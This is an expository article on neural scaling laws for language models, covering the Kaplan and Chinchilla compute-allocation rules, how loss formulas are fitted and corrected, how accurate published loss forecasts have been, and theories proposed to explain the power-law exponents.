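The trends covered six orders of magnitude in parameters, eight in compute, and just over two in data. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A single number, N, the count of parameters excluding embeddings, could therefore stand for the whole architecture. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embeddings, models with different numbers of layers no longer followed a single trend.

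The practical result was a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. For a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Training should stop well before the loss levels off, when it is still about 10% above its eventual value.

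Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own formulas could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, the data law allows the loss to fall as about C^(−0.03), but the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). Beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away and put the uncertainty in its location at a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, used about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within that range.

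### Four hundred training runs

Most developers followed the advice to spend on size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 had 178 billion and Gopher had 280 billion, and all three were trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

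The first method uses the loss curves of all the runs to find the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The second fixes nine compute budgets and trains models of different sizes on each, so smaller models get more tokens. At each budget, the loss falls and then rises as the models get larger, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola marks the best size. The third fits the five-constant formula to all the final losses.

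The three methods estimate that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, while Kaplan and colleagues estimated C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how the earlier runs set the learning rate. On the new estimates, ten times the compute should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

### Fitting the formula

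Only the third method yields a complete scaling law, and a developer can repeat it for a new kind of model. The developer first chooses a model family by fixing everything except N and D: the type of network, the mix of text, the way of splitting text into tokens, and the rules for setting the width, depth and learning rate at each size. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, usually declines during a run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the decline has to be timed to the length of the run, since planning it for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one noticeably raised the final loss. The fitted constants describe models trained with these choices, and changing the text or the way it is split into tokens changes the constants.

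The next step is to run a grid of small training runs that vary N and D separately. If every model in the grid had 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise together, and the fit could not separate their effects. Few developers can afford 400 runs. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports advice to start with five models spread across a range of sizes, include losses measured partway through training, and discard losses from the first 10 billion tokens because they are too noisy.

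The developer then searches for the five constants in

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. E is again the floor. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, however well the model is trained, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 1/2 for both penalties, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, still describe this as the dominant form, while noting that its calibration covers only training with plentiful data, in which the model sees each text once.

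To measure how close the predictions were, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so the fit penalises relative errors. They squared errors below about 0.1% but counted larger ones only in proportion to their size. This measure, called the Huber loss, stops a few bad runs from dominating the fit. An optimisation program adjusts the constants until no small change improves the fit. The program can get stuck at a mediocre solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result.

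These choices affect the answer. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to large errors, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger runs badly. Yet many papers omit such details. *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, found that 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 supplied code. The survey treats this as a general problem of reproducibility.

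### Dividing a compute budget

With the constants in hand, the developer looks for the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C. Since C = 6ND, adding 1% to the parameters costs as much as adding 1% to the tokens. The extra parameters reduce the term A/N^α by about α per cent of its value, and the extra tokens reduce B/D^β by about β per cent. If one of these gains is larger than the other, moving compute towards it lowers the loss. At the best split the gains are equal:

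α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues had reached the same condition. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

and the number of tokens follows from D = C/(6N):

D_opt = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent for N is 0.28/0.62, or 0.45, and the exponent for D is 0.55. The paper reports 0.46 for N, presumably because it used constants with more decimal places. If the two penalties shrank at the same rate, both exponents would be 1/2, and model size and data would grow in proportion.

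Along this best path, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), an exponent of 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of it.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, N^0.34 is about 7,800 and D^0.28 about 1,635. The formula gives

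1.69 + 406.4/7,800 + 410.7/1,635 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Nearly all of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data. Training on 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss about four times as much as using 1% more parameters.

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test the new rule, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937 (adding before rounding)

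Chinchilla's forecast loss is thus 0.057 nats lower than Gopher's, with a quarter of the parameters. But Chinchilla also used somewhat more compute, 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula compared with Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. The next table removes that advantage by holding compute at Gopher's level and varying only how it is split between parameters and training tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Forecast loss |
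|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 8.4 trillion | 0.162 | 0.099 | 1.951 |
| 30 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.111 | 0.134 | 1.936 |
| 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 0.083 | 0.170 | 1.944 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| 1,120 billion | 75 billion | 0.033 | 0.370 | 2.093 |

A model of Chinchilla's size would keep most of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher if it were trained with the same compute as Gopher. At a fixed compute budget, a developer can choose a model two or three times larger or smaller than the best size with only a small increase in loss, but Gopher is far enough from the best size that its loss is well above the minimum. With these fitted constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

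The table also shows the lowest loss near 30 billion parameters, at about 90 tokens per parameter, but the first two methods support a ratio close to Chinchilla's 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, trace this conflict to errors in the published constants.

When DeepMind tested the finished models, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. It also answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style tests, correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Two other differences between the models may also have contributed to these results. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser, AdamW, which lowered the loss in separate tests, and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. In a smaller experiment that kept the settings the same, Hoffmann and colleagues used 10²¹ operations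 to train each of two models. One had 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and the other had 4.74 billion, close to that of Kaplan and colleagues. The smaller model had the lower loss.

### Decisions that the formula made possible

The fitted formula estimates a model's total loss from its parameter count and the number of tokens it is trained on, both of which a developer can choose in advance. DeepMind could not have used a generalisation bound to decide to build Chinchilla, because such a bound starts from the training error, which is known only after the model is trained.

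A fitted scaling law can show that a planned run is a poor use of compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. DeepMind's constants don't strictly apply to another developer's text and tokens, but they give a loss of 1.991 for a model of that size trained on that much data. That is less than 0.003 nats below the loss they give for Gopher, for 70% more compute. Using the first of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model makes sense only with about 220 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens. A developer could conclude that collecting text had become as urgent as buying processors.

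The formula also forecasts how far the loss would fall with more compute. The best split of Gopher's compute has a forecast loss of 1.936, and the best split of ten times as much compute has a forecast loss of 1.863. Before spending the money, the developer can judge whether a reduction of 0.073 nats is commercially worth a tenfold bill. Cortes and colleagues had made the same kind of judgement about three weeks of computer time.

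The lowest training loss is often the wrong target, because a developer also pays to run the finished model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget, and describes later models that developers trained for longer so that they could be small and cheap to run. Besiroglu and colleagues consider the five-constant formula the most useful of the three methods because it gives a loss for any combination of N and D, including those chosen for these smaller models.

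Suppose a developer wants a model with only 10 billion parameters to match the loss forecast for Chinchilla. Under the formula, the model needs 14.5 trillion training tokens, and training it takes about 48% more compute than training Chinchilla. But producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model needs only a seventh as many operations as Chinchilla. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service could reach.

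That calculation uses about 29 times more text than any run in the original fit. The decision to build Chinchilla was also a long extrapolation. It relied on models with at most 16 billion parameters, and Gopher's compute was nearly 170 times the largest budget in the second method. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size begin to curve away from a straight line at high compute, which suggested that even smaller models might be best. Kaplan and colleagues had compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. They hoped for an underlying theory like the one behind the gas law, and wrote that without one it was hard to say when their laws could be trusted.

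## How accurate have the forecasts of loss been?

The natural test of a scaling law is to forecast the loss of a much larger run before anyone has seen the result. Few developers have published such forecasts. More often, researchers fit a law to small runs and compare its predictions with large runs that already exist. This is a weaker test, because researchers who know the results can keep adjusting the fit until it matches them.

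### Forecasts and results

The best-known forecast is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results, and tested it on its own code that was not in the training data. On the published graph, GPT-4's final loss lies almost exactly on the curve. But OpenAI gave no error figure and withheld GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders cannot check how close the forecast was.

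Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, published a test that outsiders can check. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They fitted their law to five small runs, which together took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and then predicted the losses of two models that each took about 300 times as much compute. One had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss.

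Gadre and colleagues' formula has four constants, because they assumed the same exponent for model size and data. Four constants can fit five runs closely even if the formula is wrong, so the evidence comes entirely from the models outside the fit. The test was not completely blind, because they had searched 435 small configurations, dropped a group that did better than the trend, and kept four after seeing that the trend also passed through models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The prediction for 900 billion tokens is more impressive, since only one of the five fitted runs had more than 20 tokens per parameter. The formula failed for models with only 5 tokens per parameter, and often for models trained on English web text and scored on computer code.

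In 2026 Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registered a forecast of loss in advance. Its Delphi suite has 88 models trained with one recipe. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), 81 of them used at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the other seven were larger runs for checking the extrapolation. The largest has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations, about 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the registered forecast for that model was off by less than 0.2%.

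In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) scored several methods on all seven of the larger Delphi runs, using the loss on Paloma, a varied collection of test text. Marin's forecasts were off by 0.018 nats on average. For losses between 2 and 3 nats that is 0.6% to 0.9%, so the figure for the largest run may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. When Li and Liu fitted the standard Chinchilla formula to the same 81 runs, it was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much, so the difference came from how the measurements were used. The lowest error, 0.009 nats, came from using TabPFN, a general-purpose neural network for predicting entries in tables, to correct the Chinchilla fit. Without that fit as a starting point, TabPFN's error was 0.053 nats.

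Marin has since registered forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. According to the site that reposted the announcement, the actual loss was lower. Lower loss is better, but the difference is still a forecasting error.

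The most ambitious of these forecasts is for a model with 535 billion parameters. Marin used four smaller runs to predict its loss at each stage of training. Over 14 measurements in the first 14.6% of the run, its predictions were off by 0.058 nats on average, about 2.6% of the loss at that point. Li and Liu froze their forecast on 25 August 2026, after seeing the first 3.8% of the run, and were off by 0.022 nats. Without those early measurements, their error was 0.079 nats, larger than Marin's. Their 90% range for the final loss is 1.85 to 2.46 nats, too wide to help with most decisions. The public log listed the run as crashed on 24 September, so the forecasts of its final loss could not yet be checked when Li and Liu wrote.

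Tests on existing runs give errors of a similar size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fits laws to 221 runs from the Chinchilla data, with up to 4 billion parameters, and predicts the loss of 24 larger ones. A power law was off by 1.3% on average, and a quadratic surface on logarithmic axes by 0.8%. A different smooth curve can do as well or better over so short an extrapolation, so a small error is weak evidence for the power law itself. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a mean error of 0.33% for laws fixed before the comparison. It also reports an error below 6% in the predicted improvement over a smaller run. This measure is stricter because it leaves out the large part of the loss that hardly changes.

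### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Two groups both found smooth laws for the loss but gave very different advice on model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated C^0.50. At Chinchilla's compute, the earlier formula gives a best size of about 820 billion parameters, nearly twelve times Chinchilla's size.

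Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to trace the source of the disagreement. They reproduced the earlier result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the setup step by step. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text; results on a second collection were similar. R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, where 1 is a perfect fit.

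| Setup | Exponent for the best model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Following Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, then calculated 0.73 by correcting for training batches that were too large.

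The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted a model's computation. The omission hardly matters for large models, but the layer accounts for most of the computation in the smallest ones. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

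Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, this was longer than the best length of the whole run, so they needed extra data to finish warmup. The problem disappeared at larger budgets, which made it seem that the extra compute should go into bigger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

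The last correction was to tune the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, for each model size. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. After tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one further setting, Porian and colleagues obtained an exponent of almost exactly 0.5. For Chinchilla's compute, their law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the timing of the learning-rate decay caused the discrepancy. The timing does affect the loss, but correcting it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup used no decay.

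Pearce and Song independently found in 2024 that the last layer had not been counted. They reanalysed the Chinchilla data and trained very small models, with at most 5 million parameters, for which the omission matters most. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song did not find the warmup problem, and that they reproduced the adjusted exponent of 0.73 instead of the raw 0.88. Both groups attribute much of the error to extrapolating a trend measured on small models.

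The R² column shows that a scaling law can fit the plotted points closely and still forecast poorly. The points followed a straight line at least as closely before the corrections as after them, but extending the uncorrected line gave the wrong forecast.

Kaplan and colleagues' forecast of the loss proved more accurate than their advice on model size. Their poor training settings raised the losses of small models, but they also left one layer out of their compute count, which made those models appear to need less compute than they did. Porian and colleagues found that the two errors nearly cancelled. When they reproduced the original setup, its curve of loss against compute closely overlapped the curve from tuned models, though they thought this might be a coincidence.

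### Faults in the fitting

Chinchilla's third method, the five-constant formula, had disagreed with the other two about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. They also found that the Chinchilla paper had printed rounded constants. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the loss that the formula attributes to limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

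The next table compares what the two sets of constants imply. The last four rows follow from the formula.

| | Published, rounded | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.0/N^0.348 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2,085/D^0.366 |
| Best model size for Gopher's compute | 30 billion | 67 billion |
| Forecast loss, Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Forecast loss, Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
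| Forecast loss, infinitely large model on Gopher's data | 1.941 | 1.949 |

The refitted constants give a best ratio of about 18 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute, in line with the first two methods and with Chinchilla itself. They cut Chinchilla's forecast advantage over Gopher from 0.057 nats to 0.026. They also imply that a large enough model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, which the published constants ruled out.

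The floor moved by 0.13 nats and one constant grew fivefold, but the forecast for Gopher changed by only 0.007. Different sets of constants can give almost the same losses near the data because a change in one offsets a change in another. The forecasts are therefore more reliable than the constants, and an estimate of the entropy of text based on the floor is likely to have a wide margin of error.

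Hoffmann and colleagues also reported far too narrow an interval for the exponent of the best model size, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. This error also arose because the program stopped early. DeepMind estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, and each time the program barely moved from its starting point.

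The second method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, has a different problem. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on noise-free losses calculated from a known formula. The method recovers the right answer only if the exponents for model size and data are equal. Otherwise, the true curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, and the parabola's lowest point lands in the wrong place. With the published Chinchilla exponents and model sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the method underestimates the best number of tokens by 5% at 10²⁴ operations. When one exponent is three times the other, the underestimate is 23%. More measurements would not remove this error, because it comes from the shape of the curve.

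Real experiments add a further error because researchers don't know the best model size in advance and often centre the range of sizes they test on the wrong one. If they miss by different amounts at different compute budgets, the estimated exponent will be wrong too. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

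How much compute an error in the token count wastes depends on how flat the loss is near its minimum. On the Llama 3 data, the parabola method gave a best token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the parabola method's count would waste 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, worth about $1.4 million. On the Chinchilla data, the estimated waste was 37.9%, which fell to 12.5% after they filtered out badly placed runs. These figures treat the direct fit as correct, although it is also an estimate.

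Outsiders had to reconstruct data from graphs to find these faults. Many papers on scaling laws supply no code, so similar mistakes probably remain in other papers. To make the fit more reliable, Czech and colleagues recommend searching only over the two exponents and solving for the other three constants exactly.

Chinchilla's main advice, to increase model size and data roughly in proportion, has nevertheless held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (September 2025) found that the original paper allows three readings of its models' parameter counts, which differ by up to 15%. The choice of reading made little difference to the fitted law or to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. When the counts were deliberately distorted, some systematic errors made the best ratio drift with compute, but the main results withstood sizeable changes. Together with the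 refit and the tuned runs of Porian and colleagues, this is good evidence for scaling the two in proportion. The specific ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less secure, because it varies with text quality and training method.

### Tuning and the straight line

A scaling law describes models trained well at every size. The best learning rate and batch size change with scale, so developers have to retune them for each model or use a rule that predicts them. If the small models are trained with poor settings, the fitted line will have the wrong slope.

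The earlier hypothetical series had a floor of 1.8 nats and reducible losses of 1.200, 1.070 and 0.953 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. If poor settings add 0.10 nats to the smallest model's loss and 0.05 to the next, but don't affect the largest, a straight line on logarithmic axes still fits all three reducible losses to within half a per cent. At 10,000 units, that line forecasts a total loss of 2.500, but a well-tuned model would reach only 2.557. Settings that suit small models but fail on large ones have the opposite effect, and the measured curve bends upwards away from the line.

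Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each cut the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets, and hardly at all at the largest. Only the tuned series gave a curve that extrapolated well. They checked it by training a model with 901 million parameters on about three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss matched the predicted trend. The search for good settings took 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations, a third more than the runs they used to fit the law.

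Practitioners now treat tuning as part of the method. The experiments in *Skaling* (2026) use near-optimal settings for every combination of model size and data, so the losses reflect the architecture rather than mistakes in tuning. Delphi's recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs, in inverse proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.3. That rule alone gives the run with 628 billion tokens about a fifth of the learning rate of a run with 2.5 billion. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that what a model learns depends on numerical precision and on noise in the updates, neither of which appears in the usual formula.

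Papers differ on how small the models used to fit a scaling law can be. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* judged laws fitted to small models unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that with rigorous tuning the laws hold even at a few million parameters, though researchers must still extrapolate them with care.

A sceptic could object, as with the runs that Hestness and colleagues retuned, that developers tune until the points line up. Porian and colleagues even suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings. The objection is fair for a graph of finished runs, but it is much weaker against a forecast like Delphi's, because Marin fixed the recipe and the predicted loss before the large run, and the result could still have missed. Such a forecast shows that this particular recipe scales predictably, which is all a developer who intends to use it needs to know.

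A recipe that works for one model can fail partway through training a larger one, and a curve fitted to stable runs does not predict such failures. In a retrospective on an earlier model with 32 billion parameters, Marin explains that it reused the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the recipe transferred, but after about 70,000 steps the loss became unstable and the team had to intervene.

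### How much accuracy to expect

For a pretraining run with up to about 300 times the compute of the runs in the fit, an error of 1% or less in the forecast loss is realistic. This assumes that the developer uses the same training recipe, mix of text and tokenizer, tunes the settings at each scale, and stays near the ratios of tokens to parameters already tested. Accuracy also depends on training on new rather than repeated text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a study in which many runs repeated their training text, fits a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters. For models 2 to 20 times larger, trained on up to 64 passes through the same text, the law's typical error was about 8%.

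An error of 1% is larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is irreducible. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the best model for Gopher's compute has a loss of 1.978 nats, of which only 0.161 is reducible. One per cent of the total is 0.020 nats, about as much as doubling the compute would lower the loss. Gadre and colleagues' error of 0.7% would correspond to the gain from about 65% more compute, and the 0.2% reported for Delphi to the gain from about 15% more. A forecast with an error close to 0.2% can help a developer decide whether to pay for ten times the compute, which lowers the loss by 0.054 nats. A forecast with a 1% error can barely distinguish Gopher from Chinchilla, whose forecast losses differ by 0.026 nats.

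Forecast errors also grow with the distance extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of that distance, and that having to estimate the floor widens it further. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the reducible loss is off by about 6% at 300 times the compute and 10% at 10,000 times. In the Gopher example, those errors are only 0.5% and 0.8% of the total loss. A forecast can therefore be close to the total loss but have a much larger percentage error in the reducible loss, which is the improvement that remains.

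Published forecasts may also be more accurate than forecasts overall, and nobody outside the companies knows how many private ones missed. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) notes that scaling studies usually rely on a single collection of closely related models, so an error measured on one family may not apply to another. For extrapolations by a factor of 10,000, the main public evidence is still OpenAI's graph for GPT-4.

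## Is there a theory that explains the power laws?

The learning curves that theorists derived from statistical mechanics did not explain the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured in language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, still described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood and listed at least three competing explanations. More have appeared since, including one that calculates an exponent from the statistics of text.

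An explanation could add to a good fit by identifying the conditions under which the power law holds, and so where extrapolation should fail. It could also show whether the exponent can be improved. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the reducible loss of today's models falls as about C^(−1/6) when compute is allocated well, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. At C^(−1/2), Liu's most optimistic estimate for future designs, the same increase would remove about two thirds.

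Many processes produce a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the line is weak evidence for any one of them. A theory is more convincing if researchers can use it to calculate the exponent from something other than the loss curve it is meant to explain.

### Dividing a smooth surface into cells

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes a geometric cause for the power laws. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but a trained network may map photographs onto a manifold with far fewer dimensions, keeping only what matters for the task.

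Suppose the correct output varies smoothly over a manifold with d dimensions, and the network divides it into N cells, about one per parameter. If each cell has sides of length s, then N = s^(−d). Within each cell the network fits a flat patch, which misses the true surface by an amount proportional to s². The reducible loss is proportional to the square of that error, or s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

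reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the sides takes 16 times as many parameters in four dimensions, and about nine quadrillion (2^53) times as many in 53 dimensions. If d is that large, even a huge increase in model size hardly changes the resolution, which would explain why the power law holds over so many orders of magnitude.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate random ones with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' final layer, and the estimate closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. For language, the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies about 53 dimensions, but a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters gave an estimate of at least 90.

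Strictly, 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, since a function with a simple structure is easier to fit. For 90 dimensions the bound is 0.044, so the measured exponent of 0.076 satisfies it, but the bound is a poor estimate of that value. The mismatch grows if the fit includes a floor, as Chinchilla's does, because its exponent of 0.34 would imply only 12 dimensions. The estimates of d are also less reliable above about 20 dimensions, and the tokens of a single passage gave a value of only 7.

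Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the same reasoning to data. As training examples fill the manifold, the distance from a new example to the nearest one shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss of a very large model again falls with an exponent proportional to 1/d. The loss of a fixed-size model instead approaches that model's limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. They observed both kinds of scaling in standard networks, but the link between exponent and dimension was less clear for ordinary image collections than for artificial data.

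### Learning the rare skills last

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) assumes that a network learns many separate skills and facts, such as how to continue a numbered list, and that it either has or lacks each one. It also assumes that the network learns the most common skills first, and that the k-th most common skill helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once the network has n skills, adding up the shares of all the missing ones gives a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α).

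If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the exponent for model size is α. If the network also learns a skill only after it has appeared some minimum number of times in the training text, learning ten times as many skills takes 10^(α+1) times as much text, because the rarest of them is that much rarer. The exponent for data is then α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for model size.

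Published exponents mostly contradict this. Chinchilla's original exponent of 0.34 for model size implies 0.25 for data, not far from the fitted 0.28. But in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size, as it was for Kaplan and colleagues. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the skills model can predict the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

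The mechanism works on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies, and their networks learned each subtask suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. To look for skills in a real language model, they took the smallest Pythia model and grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The researchers also estimated the exponent from the losses of six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh that was off the trend, and got 1.08.

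They estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the 1.24. That allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44, including both 0.076 and 0.34, so the test was very unlikely to fail. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements hidden in the average.

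### Packing features into too few dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from a network's width, m, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. A language model's width is a few thousand at most, but the model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens as well as more abstract concepts, or features. The model gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the overlaps cause errors.

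Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. Among 50,000 directions, the largest squared overlap is at least 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and at least 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width m roughly halves the interference, so this part of the loss should be proportional to 1/m.

Liu and colleagues checked this with a small network that compresses and reconstructs lists of up to 10,240 features. They controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting one training setting. With little overlap, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the skills model. With strong overlap, the exponent was close to 1 whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly, though very steep power laws gave larger exponents. Liu and colleagues also found strong overlap in four families of openly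 released language models, whose loss fell roughly as 1/m.

An exponent of 1 for width, m, is compatible with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for the number of parameters, N. N is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. If developers increase width and depth in proportion, N grows as m³, so 1/m scales as N^(−1/3), which is an exponent of about 0.33.

### An exponent calculated from text

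In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent for training data from two measured properties of a text. Their central idea is that more training text lets a model use tokens further back.

They begin by measuring the correlation between tokens n positions apart. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the two occur at that distance with how often this would happen by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens with distance as n^(−β).

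A training set of D tokens gives only an estimate of these correlations, with a random error proportional to D^(−1/2). A model can learn from tokens n positions back only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest usable context:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). If a model makes good use of all the context within its reach, its reducible loss equals the entropy that remains at n*, measured from that limit. Substituting n* gives

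reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

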